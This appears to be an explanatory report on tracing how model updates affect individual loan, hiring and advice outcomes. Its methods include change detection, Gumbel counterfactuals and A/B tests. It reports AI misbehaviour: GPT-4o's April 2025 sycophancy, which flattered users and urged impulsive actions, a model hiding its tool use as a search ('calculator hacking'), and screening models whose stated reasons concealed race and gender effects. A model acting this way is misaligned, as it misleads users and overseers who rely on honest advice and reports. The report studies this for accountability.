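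A deployer may not know that a switch has taken place. Providers commonly offer dated versions that are supposed to stay the same, but they may still change the model itself or the software or hardware that runs it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. An endpoint is a model as served by a particular provider. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary a little even between identical requests, so they looked for lasting shifts in the averages.

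They found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might have expected to be more stable. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record of when models really changed, and at least one shift was probably only a change in how the software displayed tokens. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

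This method works only if the provider returns probabilities, and just 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. Those endpoints returned probabilities for only the top 5 to 20 tokens. A deployer could use these to estimate the model's confidence, but calculating the drift of its internal states or Hamman and colleagues' stability score requires access to the model's inner workings.

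Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected changes without needing token probabilities. They searched for prompts on which two next tokens are almost tied and set the temperature as low as possible. The software divides the tokens' scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies small differences. With an exact tie, each token appears half the time. If an update raises one token's score 0.01 above the other's and the temperature is 0.001, that token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so it appears almost every time.

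They monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched an entry in the provider Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model now went to a different model with 14 billion parameters. *You've Changed* (2025) detects changes from longer samples of ordinary text, and suggests that developers share the cost through community-run observatories.

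A detector of this kind can show a lender that the model changed on a certain day, but not whose result changed. To look for changed results, the lender could resend a fixed set of past applications every week, including many near the cut-off, where a small change in the model can easily flip the answer, as with the tied prompts. It would have to send each application several times to measure how much the answers vary when the model hasn't changed. The lender could then see which of those past applicants the new version treats differently. It couldn't make this comparison for people who applied after an unannounced change, because the old version would no longer be available.

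Some faults affect only some of the requests to a model. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Two loan applicants assessed in the same minute, under the same model name, could have received answers of different quality. To identify which applicant was affected, the lender would have needed the provider's records of how each request was handled, since the model's name and the time would not have been enough.

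### What to store for a later re-run

A deployer that wants to keep a paired re-run possible for a language model would have to store more than the applicant's file. The logs that the AI Act will require may contain only part of this:

1. The full text sent to the model, including standing instructions, the template that turned the record into sentences, and any documents the software added.
2. The model's dated version, the provider and platform, and the time of the request. An undated name such as "gpt-5-mini" may later lead to a different version.
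3. The settings, such as temperature, maximum length and reasoning mode, and the random seed if the provider allows one.
4. The complete answer, with token probabilities where the provider returns them.
5. The rule or software that turned the answer into a decision, and anything a member of staff changed.
6. The weights of any model the deployer fine-tuned, including the general model underneath, or a contract that obliges the provider to keep them and run them on request.
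7. Both versions' results for every application received while both were available.

A lender that has lost a model's weights cannot rely on the training data to replace them. Fine-tuning again on the same examples with a different seed may produce an equally accurate model that gives a different result for the applicant who asked about the change.

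## Language models that screen job applicants, where chance enters the decision

A language model picks its words partly at random. An employer that has kept the old and new versions of its screening model can therefore run both on the same résumé and still not know whether the applicant was denied an interview because of the update.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which applicants for information technology jobs to interview. They took 111 real résumés and made versions of each with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The instructions worked when the prompts were short and artificial. In the four models with public weights, the interview rates of Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage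 points on average. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, text from its careers page or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by race or gender by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, and they also appeared in leading commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

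### Editing the model's activations

As a model reads a résumé, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks narrowed the gaps by changing these numbers while the model ran:

1. They ran the model on synthetic texts about people of each race and averaged the activations for each group, layer by layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its typical variation, and rescaled the list to length 1. This gave a direction $u$ that tracks race.
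3. They calculated the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' averages along that direction.
4. As the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint along $u$ and left the rest of it unchanged.

They did the same for gender. For a single direction, the edit turns an activation $v$ into

$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v, u\rangle - b\bigr)\,u,$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along $u$. If texts about white people average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 1, the midpoint is 2, and an activation at 2.7 moves to 2. The edit doesn't alter the model's weights, so an employer can switch it on and off and has the old and new systems on the same computer.

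With the edit, the gaps averaged over the four instructions were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. Under one instruction, one model still had a gender gap of 5.4 points. The edit lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The table shows average interview rates for the prompts that used text from Meta's careers page.

| | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
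|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small 24B** | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| **Gemma-3 12B** | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |
| **Gemma-3 27B** | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| **Gemma-2 27B** | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The edit nearly closed the gap in both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B. In Mistral, Black applicants lost about 13 points and white applicants gained nothing, whereas in Gemma-3 12B both groups gained, white applicants more than Black applicants.

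These group rates don't identify individuals. By the reasoning Kallus applied to totals, anywhere from 13% to 46% of the Black applicants could have lost a recommendation from Mistral, with others gaining one. To identify them, an employer would need to run every résumé as submitted through the model twice, with and without the edit. Looking up who had stated their race wouldn't be enough, because the edit can also affect applicants whose résumés signal race indirectly. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with a college affiliation, the models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges, and the edit reduced that gap too.

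Karvonen and Marks give one count of individual résumés, the 63 cases in which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when they changed the name and pronouns. Some of these decisions may have flipped by chance. The count also compares two versions of an applicant under one model, so it doesn't show how changing the model would affect an applicant's outcome. The model's written reasons didn't help explain the flips, since none mentioned race or gender, even when the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé.

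### How one résumé gets two verdicts

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. If "Yes" scores 1.4 and "No" scores 1.0, and no other token has a realistic chance, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, so the model will recommend the same applicant for an interview on about six runs out of ten.

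Suppose an employer updates its model, and the probability of "Yes" for one applicant falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The new model outputs "No". If the employer then runs the old model and gets "Yes", it has learned very little about whether the update changed her outcome. Two runs of the old model would give different answers for her 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while one run of each model would give different answers 50% of the time. Almost all the differences that such a comparison finds would therefore have appeared without any update.

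### Reusing the random numbers

A method called the Gumbel-max trick separates the model's contribution from that of chance. The software draws a random number $g_t$ for each token $t$, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_t\,\bigl[\log p_t + g_t\bigr].$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution. The software can generate each one by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating $-\ln(-\ln u)$. With this distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it. These numbers are the only random part of the choice, so the employer can fix them and use the same ones with the other model.

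| | "Yes" | "No" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random numbers** | 0.30 | 0.50 | |
| **New model (log-probabilities −0.69 and −0.69)** | −0.39 | −0.19 | No |
| **Old model (log-probabilities −0.51 and −0.92)** | −0.21 | −0.42 | Yes |

With these draws, the old model would have recommended her. If the number for "No" had been 1.50, both models would have refused her.

To save storage space, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator, which is a short list of integers, and regenerate the random numbers when they need them. Storing the numbers themselves would take far more space, because a vocabulary can contain over 100,000 tokens and each needs its own number at every step. PyTorch, a popular library for running models, already uses the Gumbel-max method by default, according to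 *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025).

### 20%, 60% or 100%

If the employer saved nothing, it can only ask how likely the old model would have been to recommend this applicant, given that the new one rejected her. The answer depends on how the two models' random draws are related.

If both models use the same random numbers, the new model refuses her whenever the number for "No" is higher than the number for "Yes", which happens 50% of the time. The old model favors "Yes" by 0.41 (the difference between −0.51 and −0.92), so it refuses her only when the number for "No" is higher by more than 0.41, which happens 40% of the time. So in 10% of all cases, the new model refuses her and the old one doesn't. If the new model refuses her, the chance that the old one would have recommended her is 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

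If the draws are independent, the new model's refusal is no evidence about the old model's draw, so the chance is still 60%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove both results in general for models that choose between two answers.

The probabilities alone allow a wider range. Imagine 100 applicants exactly like her.

| | New model refuses, old recommends | New model refuses, old refuses | New model recommends, old recommends | New model recommends, old refuses | Chance for a refused applicant |
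|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared numbers** | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 20% |
| **Independent draws** | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| **Opposed draws** | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 100% |

In every row, the old model recommends 60 applicants and the new one 50. The first column, which counts applicants the old model recommends and the new one refuses, can't fall below 10, because the new model recommends at most 50 of the old model's 60. It can't exceed 50, because the new model refuses only 50 applicants. So the old model recommends between 20% and 100% of the applicants the new one refuses.

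Ordinary software could produce the last row, even though it looks contrived. Another common way to sample is to draw one number between 0 and 1 and pick the answer whose slice of that range contains it. Suppose the old model's software lists "Yes" first and the new model's lists "No" first. The old model then recommends her if the number is below 0.6, and the new one refuses her if it is below 0.5. So whenever the new model refuses her, the old one would have recommended her with the same number.

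### Why more data can't settle it

If the employer ran each model a million times on her résumé, it would estimate the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 very precisely, but all three rows would still fit the results. The rows differ only in how a draw from one model is paired with a draw from the other, and no applicant ever gets a real decision from both. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, make the general point that two descriptions of a system can predict the same results for every possible experiment and still imply different outcomes for what would have happened in a particular case.

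Something other than data has to justify the choice of method. Chatzi and colleagues prefer the Gumbel-max method for a property called counterfactual stability: if a change makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the others, the model still chooses it. Suppose the old model had a 40% chance of refusing an applicant and did refuse her. If the update raised that chance to 50%, the new model would certainly refuse her too. With independent draws, she could be recommended even though the update only hurt her chances. Ravfogel and colleagues argue mathematically that if each option gets a fixed score plus its own random number, all from one distribution, then with more than two options only the Gumbel distribution reproduces the model's probabilities. This argument rules out other distributions, but it assumes that the model chooses by adding random numbers to fixed scores. Chatzi and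 colleagues also cite later work by Haugh and Singal, who argue that stability suits some applications and not others.

The shared-numbers answer is probably closer to what an applicant means when she asks whether she lost the interview because of the update, since it keeps the random numbers fixed and changes only the model. The independent answer fits the question of how she would do if the employer went back to the old model and considered her again. An employer that saved the generator's state can get a definite yes or no instead of 20%. But that answer assumes the old model would have used the same random numbers. If the employer had never updated, its software might have processed her application a second later with different ones.

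### Recovering random numbers that nobody saved

Ravfogel and colleagues also show how to work backwards from an answer to random numbers that could have produced it. For the refused applicant, the steps are:

1. Draw the winning total for "No" from the Gumbel distribution, say 0.40.
2. Draw a total for "Yes" from the same distribution shifted by its log-probability, accepting only values below 0.40, say −0.10.
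3. Subtract the new model's log-probabilities to get the random numbers, 1.09 for "No" and 0.59 for "Yes".
4. Add these to the old model's log-probabilities. "No" gets 0.17 and "Yes" gets 0.08, so the old model also refuses her.

These numbers are one set that fits, not the ones the software used. If the employer repeats the procedure many times, the old model recommends her in about 20% of the repetitions. For a one-word verdict, this reproduces the earlier calculation. For a longer answer, which has no simple formula, it gives the employer a sample of texts that the old model might have written with the same luck.

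*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that treats students' essays as though a language model had written them, recovers the random numbers behind each one, and reuses them to generate an improved version close to the student's own. On a set of short summaries, reusing the numbers raised the similarity to the original from 0.31 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical. When teachers saw a difference in similarity between these rewrites and ones from a plain prompt, they judged the method's rewrites closer to the original 62% of the time.

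McNichols and colleagues caution that their results describe the stand-in model, not how students write. An employer that had lost its screening model and used a similar one to recover the numbers would have the same problem. Their recovery step also takes a shortcut that slightly distorts the odds, and for the refused applicant it would give about 18% instead of 20%. This distortion hardly matters for rewriting essays, but an employer estimating an applicant's chances should use the original method.

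### What happens to longer texts

The experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues come closest to a deployer's situation, because they run a model with the same random numbers before and after an intervention. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, one of the most precise interventions they tried. They then took 500 sentences that began with the first five words of a Wikipedia sentence, most of which had nothing to do with the Louvre. The edited model's versions differed from the originals by 10% to 15%, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. In another test, instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of following instructions) changed Llama 3's text about an Egyptian weightlifter to describe a squash player instead.

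The Louvre edit was also unreliable on sentences about the Louvre itself. Of 75 sentences that originally placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit and the rest still placed it in Paris.

Chatzi and colleagues changed a word in the text instead of changing the model. Across 4,000 altered answers from two models, the rest of the answer stayed closer to the original when they reused the random numbers than when they drew new ones. Even with the same random numbers, though, renaming a story's sea captain from Lyra to Maeve left the beginning identical but changed the ending from a lonely captain to a reunited couple. In another test, Llama 3 invented census records in which men and women had the same median income. When Chatzi and colleagues switched a person's sex and reused the random numbers, some incomes changed, and the changes tended to favour men, which the medians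 alone did not show.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) also applies the method, to estimate what a model that controls a system would have done if the user had worded the request differently. An employer that rewrites its screening prompt but keeps the model faces a similar question.

A long answer weakens the link between the two runs. Suppose the employer asks for a short assessment before the verdict, and the old model's fifth word is "strong" where the new model's was "adequate". The probabilities of all later words then depend on different text. Each random number is also tied to a position in the answer, so if one assessment is a word longer, the number that helped decide the verdict in one run may help choose a comma in the other. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that when two models were very different, sharing random numbers had almost no effect on how often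 both succeeded. For a large update, the "same luck" answer may be little better than an independent draw.

### Models that divide words differently

The method also requires both models to use the same vocabulary, because each random number belongs to a token. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its original vocabulary. A model from another provider may have one token for "interview" where the old one had two, so the random numbers can't be matched between the models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both models into ones that write one character at a time. The conversion relies on approximations, and they warn that it might change how the models perform. If the models only need to answer "Yes" or "No", the employer could avoid the problem by assigning one random number to each answer and using the same two numbers for both models.

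### Variation at zero temperature

Results can vary even if an employer tries to remove chance by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always output its most probable token. This is because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

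On a graphics processor, the order can depend on which other requests are in the same batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that this is a main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers. An applicant's result could therefore depend on who else was using the service at that moment, even though nobody was comparing her with them.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these variations on four models and several types of processor by running the same questions alongside different batches of other questions. The token probabilities varied noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. All the models behaved similarly. An applicant with a 97% chance of "Yes" is unlikely to be affected, but one at 50.1% could lose her recommendation because of rounding. Each model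 ran on a single processor, so Fu and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on the variation. They also suggest that the probabilities from one run may be enough to estimate how much the output would vary. An employer that stored them could identify the decisions that were too close to 50% to be reliable.

*Stochastic CHAOS* describes specially written software that gives identical results however requests are batched. Without it, an employer that replays a stored decision has to decide how much deviation to tolerate. *DiFR* (2025) proposes a way to check providers by regenerating the text with the same random seed and measuring how far each of the provider's tokens was from being selected in the rerun. Rounding would produce a small gap, while a large one suggests a different model or different settings. An employer could run this check on the new model before comparing it with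 the old one.

### Telling applicants their chances

An employer can avoid choosing between 20% and 60% by reporting each model's probability of recommending the applicant: "Our previous model had a 60% chance of recommending you for an interview. The current one has a 50% chance." This is true no matter how the two models' random draws are related. But the applicant still wouldn't know whether the change lost her an interview, and the employer could truthfully say the same to someone with the same probabilities whom the new model recommended.

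The employer can add a range that is also true under every assumption. If the new model refused her, the chance that the old one would have recommended her lies between

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}}\right).$$

| Old model's chance of "Yes" | New model's chance of "Yes" | Range for a refused applicant |
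|---|---|---|
| **98%** | 3% | 98% to 100% |
| **60%** | 50% | 20% to 100% |
| **5%** | 3% | 2% to 5% |

The employer can tell the first applicant that the answer is almost certainly yes, and the third that it is almost certainly no. How the draws are paired matters only for applicants between these two cases, and for them the range is too wide to be very useful.

If the model gives a one-word verdict, the employer can read the probability of each verdict directly, provided the model's provider supplies it. If the model writes an assessment first, the employer has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs. With 100 runs of each version, a measured drop of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14 points. With 1,000 runs, the margin is about 4 points. Using the same random numbers for both versions can reduce the number of runs needed. In tests by Corvelo Benz and colleagues,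 it cut the number needed to compare two similar models by up to 75%. It can't show what would have happened to one person, however.

An employer that can read the probabilities doesn't need a random draw. It could recommend everyone whose probability is above a cut-off, such as 55%. With that cut-off, the old model would have recommended this applicant and the new one would not. A paired re-run would give the same answer every time, unless a probability was so close to the cut-off that rounding changed the result.

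### When a recruiter decides

If a recruiter makes the final choice, an applicant whom the model recommends may still not get an interview. Suppose a recruiter looks only at recommended applicants and interviews 70% of them. The applicant's overall chance of an interview then fell from 42% under the old model to 35% under the new one. Given that the new model did not recommend her, her chance of an interview under the old model would have been 14% if both models used the same random numbers, 42% if their draws were independent, and anywhere from 14% to 70% if nothing is assumed about how the draws are related.

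The 70% depends on the other applicants, and the update itself may change it. In the prompts with Meta's text, the edit raised the share of applicants whom Gemma-3 12B recommended from 53% to 67%. A recruiter with the same number of interview slots would have to cut the share of recommended applicants she interviews from 70% to about 56%. If the edit left an applicant's chance of a recommendation at 60%, her chance of an interview would still fall from 42% to 34%.

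The employer can't recreate the recruiter's original decision by showing her the old model's recommendation now, because she may remember the applicant, know that someone has complained, or have already filled the job. The employer can tell the applicant how the update changed the chance of a recommendation, but it would have to guess what the recruiter would have done with the file.

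## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, a changed reward signal

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Many users were asking for advice about their own decisions, though OpenAI wasn't deciding anything about them itself. A woman who left her job after asking ChatGPT whether she should might want to know if the update changed the advice, and if she would have stayed without the update.

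### How a reward shapes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the reinforcement learning that forms part of its chat models' training. The model writes responses to a prompt, which are scored on a set of reward signals. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make highly scored responses more likely and poorly scored ones less likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, safe and popular with users, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

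Suppose a user asks about a risky business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The old reward uses only a primary signal. The new one gives that signal a weight of 70% and adds users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a weight of 30%. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Candid reply** | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
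| **Flattering reply** | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The primary signal still counts for more than twice as much as the thumbs, yet the flattering reply now wins. OpenAI's account gives no formula, but in a standard version of reinforcement learning, which penalises the model for straying too far from its starting point, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

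Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the two replies start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the chance of the flattering reply is 12% under the old reward and 52% under the new one.

The reward appears in this formula for every reply to every prompt. Real training uses only a sample of prompts, but the model answers all prompts with the same weights, so a habit it learns from prompts about business plans can carry over to questions about medication. A lender that lowers its credit-score cut-off from 680 to 670 can tell which scores the change affected, but OpenAI had no such rule to consult because nobody had written an instruction to flatter people.

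An experiment with a much smaller model supports the idea that training on people's preferences encourages sycophancy. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 on people's ratings of earlier chatbot replies, then had 530 participants from 52 countries talk to the resulting models. The fine-tuned models were 0.50 points more sycophantic, on a scale from 1 to 10, than the other models in the experiment. Participants' ratings were also 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy, after adjusting for reply length and three other traits.

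### The update and its withdrawal

In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and tried to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had said in a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

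The updated model did more than pay compliments. By OpenAI's description, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reaction, and later called that decision wrong.

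The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. On Sunday night, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI can't tell from these dates alone which version answered a particular user during the rollout or the rollback. Users in the trial had used the updated model before the launch, and from Sunday night it ran under new instructions. Even to tell someone that she had used the sycophantic version, OpenAI would need a record of which model and instructions produced each reply.

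### Re-running a single prompt

If OpenAI kept such records, it could run a user's stored prompt on both versions, though it would need to do so many times because of sampling noise. It might find that the old version praised her plan in 20 of 100 runs and the new one in 80, and it could truthfully tell her so.

OpenAI now does something similar before it releases models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It cuts off a stored conversation after one of the user's messages and has the candidate model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations to estimate how often new models would misbehave in 20 ways. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

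The method could be a first step toward telling individual users how a model change affected their replies, but OpenAI deliberately strips out account identifiers before the analysis and reports only aggregate results. It also leaves out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let it use their data to improve models. These choices protect privacy, but they prevent OpenAI from contacting the people whose replies would have been different.

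A re-run also has to reproduce everything else the model received. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which they call "calculator hacking", 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service. For a ChatGPT user in April 2025, a re-run would have to include the system prompt and whatever ChatGPT had stored about her at the time. Outsiders have even less control over these conditions. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on software for recording the work of AI agents, treats re-running a prompt on a hosted model a month later as "a new experiment", because such models drift.

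### Where a three-turn conversation stops being comparable

Suppose a user, Dana, writes on 26 April that she is thinking of leaving her job to sell candles, and asks for an opinion. The updated model calls the plan inspired and urges her to trust her instincts. She replies that she will resign on Friday and asks for help with the letter. The model writes it and praises her courage. In her third message, she mentions that her husband is worried about money, and the model assures her that bold people often face doubt.

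OpenAI can run the old version on Dana's first message, and the output is a question about how many months of savings she has. The comparison is valid because both versions received the same text.

The second reply is harder to compare. Dana asked for a resignation letter because the model had just encouraged her. If $m_1$ is her first message and $r_1$ the reply, her second message is

$$m_2 = u(m_1, r_1),$$

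where $u$ stands for Dana herself. OpenAI has a copy of both models but no copy of $u$. It knows what she wrote after the praise, and nobody knows what she would have written after a question about her savings. It could try to get a second reply from the old version in three ways:

| Text given to the old version | What its reply would show |
|---|---|
| **The stored conversation, with the praise** | How the old version would have continued after praise that it might never have given |
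| **Its own question about savings, then Dana's stored request for a letter** | How it handles a user who ignores its question, which Dana might not have done |
| **Its own question, then an answer that someone invents for Dana** | How the conversation might have gone with a person like her |

The stored conversation gives the most useful result because it isolates the update's effect on that one reply, but it leaves out how the first reply affected everything after it. If both versions write the same polite letter, OpenAI might conclude that the update made no difference at this point, even though Dana might never have asked the old version for a letter. By the third turn, her message depends on two earlier replies, and with the old version she might have stopped before then.

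A lender can avoid the problem that Holland described by re-running its software, but the problem still applies to a conversation, because a person writes half of it. Asking Dana to repeat the conversation with the old version wouldn't help, because she has already read the praise and may already have resigned.

Software can simulate the missing person's replies, with mixed results. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions between programmers and AI coding agents. Each simulator worked from a list of what the real user had wanted and what had made them object. An AI judge scored single simulated replies at 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones. For three replies in a row, the score fell to 44.9, the highest of any method they tested. A programmer's next request is probably easier to predict than Dana's response to a question about her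 savings.

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated participants, who overall ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants did. But when the simulated participants held their own conversations, they picked an individual participant's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A simulated Dana might therefore help OpenAI estimate how users in general would have responded, but it would be a poor basis for telling Dana what she would have done.

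### What a randomised test can tell one user

OpenAI had another source of evidence. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the new version and the rest the old one, then compares the groups. The users respond to whatever their version writes, so the test covers whole conversations and needs no replay. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups estimates the update's average effect:

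$$\text{average effect} = \overline{Y}_{\text{new}} - \overline{Y}_{\text{old}},$$

where $\overline{Y}$ is the average outcome in a group.

In a hypothetical test, 100,000 people who ask about leaving their jobs use the old version and another 100,000 use the new one. Within a month, 3,000 people in the first group and 3,400 in the second resign. It is valid to conclude that the update raised the group's resignation rate by 0.4 percentage points. But Dana, who used the new version and resigned, could be one of the roughly 400 extra people or one of the 3,000 who would have resigned anyway.

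Even that division assumes that the update never kept anyone from resigning. If it did, more than 400 people must have resigned because of it. The chance that Dana would not have resigned with the old version is therefore anywhere from 12% (400 of 3,400) to 100%, by the reasoning Kallus applied to totals.

OpenAI's real test was less useful to her because it measured things like thumbs-up ratings, which of two replies users preferred, and how much they used ChatGPT. A flattering model can do well on all of these while giving bad advice. Also, once the rollout was complete, no users remained on the old version for comparison, unless OpenAI had held some back.

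### Several changes in one update

Dana might also ask which part of the update produced the praise. OpenAI named three changes, "among others". To divide an effect among three changes with Shapley values, OpenAI would need a model for every combination of them. That would take eight models, including the old one with none of the changes and the new one with all three, and five changes would take 32.

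OpenAI usually tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it may already have had a version with each change alone. With the old and new models, it would then have had five of the eight. The three missing models, which have two changes each, are important because OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial on its own but that the changes together may have made the model sycophantic.

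Suppose each change alone raises a sycophancy score by 1 point, any two raise it by 3, and all three raise it by 12. The changes are interchangeable, so each gets a Shapley value of 4. But removing any one of them from the finished update would lower the score by 9. A user who heard that the thumbs signal was responsible for a third of the problem would underestimate how much removing it would have helped. In this example, testing each change separately would also have made it look nearly harmless.

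OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. Memory could therefore have made the model more sycophantic in Dana's conversation even if its average effect was close to zero.

OpenAI can still compare her first reply under the two versions, because the whole update is one intervention. It could truthfully tell her that the update made praise more likely, but not that other people's thumbs-up ratings were the reason.

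### Whether flattery changes what people do

The update could change a reply without changing the user's outcome. Dana might have ignored the praise, or she might have resigned no matter what ChatGPT told her. Experiments since the update have measured how people respond to sycophantic models, and their results differ on how much harm to expect.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with a model for eight turns. Some got a model that endorsed their behaviour, and others got one that disapproved of it. The first group felt 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and were 13% more likely to want to use the model again.

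Cheng and colleagues measured intentions rather than actions, right after the chat. They also had no neutral model for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The disapproving model may therefore have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic.

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) included people who got no AI advice. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before any advice, they indicated which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the advice to push people further apart.

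This is good evidence that a somewhat sycophantic adviser can still be informative. It is less reassuring about the April update, which replaced one chatbot with a more sycophantic one. The experiment's closest match to the update is its comparison of the ordinary chatbot with a version instructed to be more sycophantic. The extra sycophancy weakened the convergence, so people's choices stayed closer to where they had started, though no further apart than without AI. If the April update had the same effect, it did less to temper Dana's enthusiasm than the old version would have, though she may still have been no worse off than if she had asked nobody.

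User preferences also differed between the two experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred endorsement to disapproval. People may like some agreement but dislike a lot of it, which could help explain why OpenAI's trial users approved of a model that drew complaints soon after launch.

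Advice may also not change behaviour at all. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither changed what they did in a task with real incentives. None of these experiments tested the April update, and an average from any of them would leave Dana as uncertain as an A/B test would.

### Is a public notice enough?

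OpenAI informed users through its two public posts. It admitted that it had not announced the update properly and promised to describe even subtle changes in future, along with their known limitations. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the longer post in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, comparing it to a good postmortem after a service outage.

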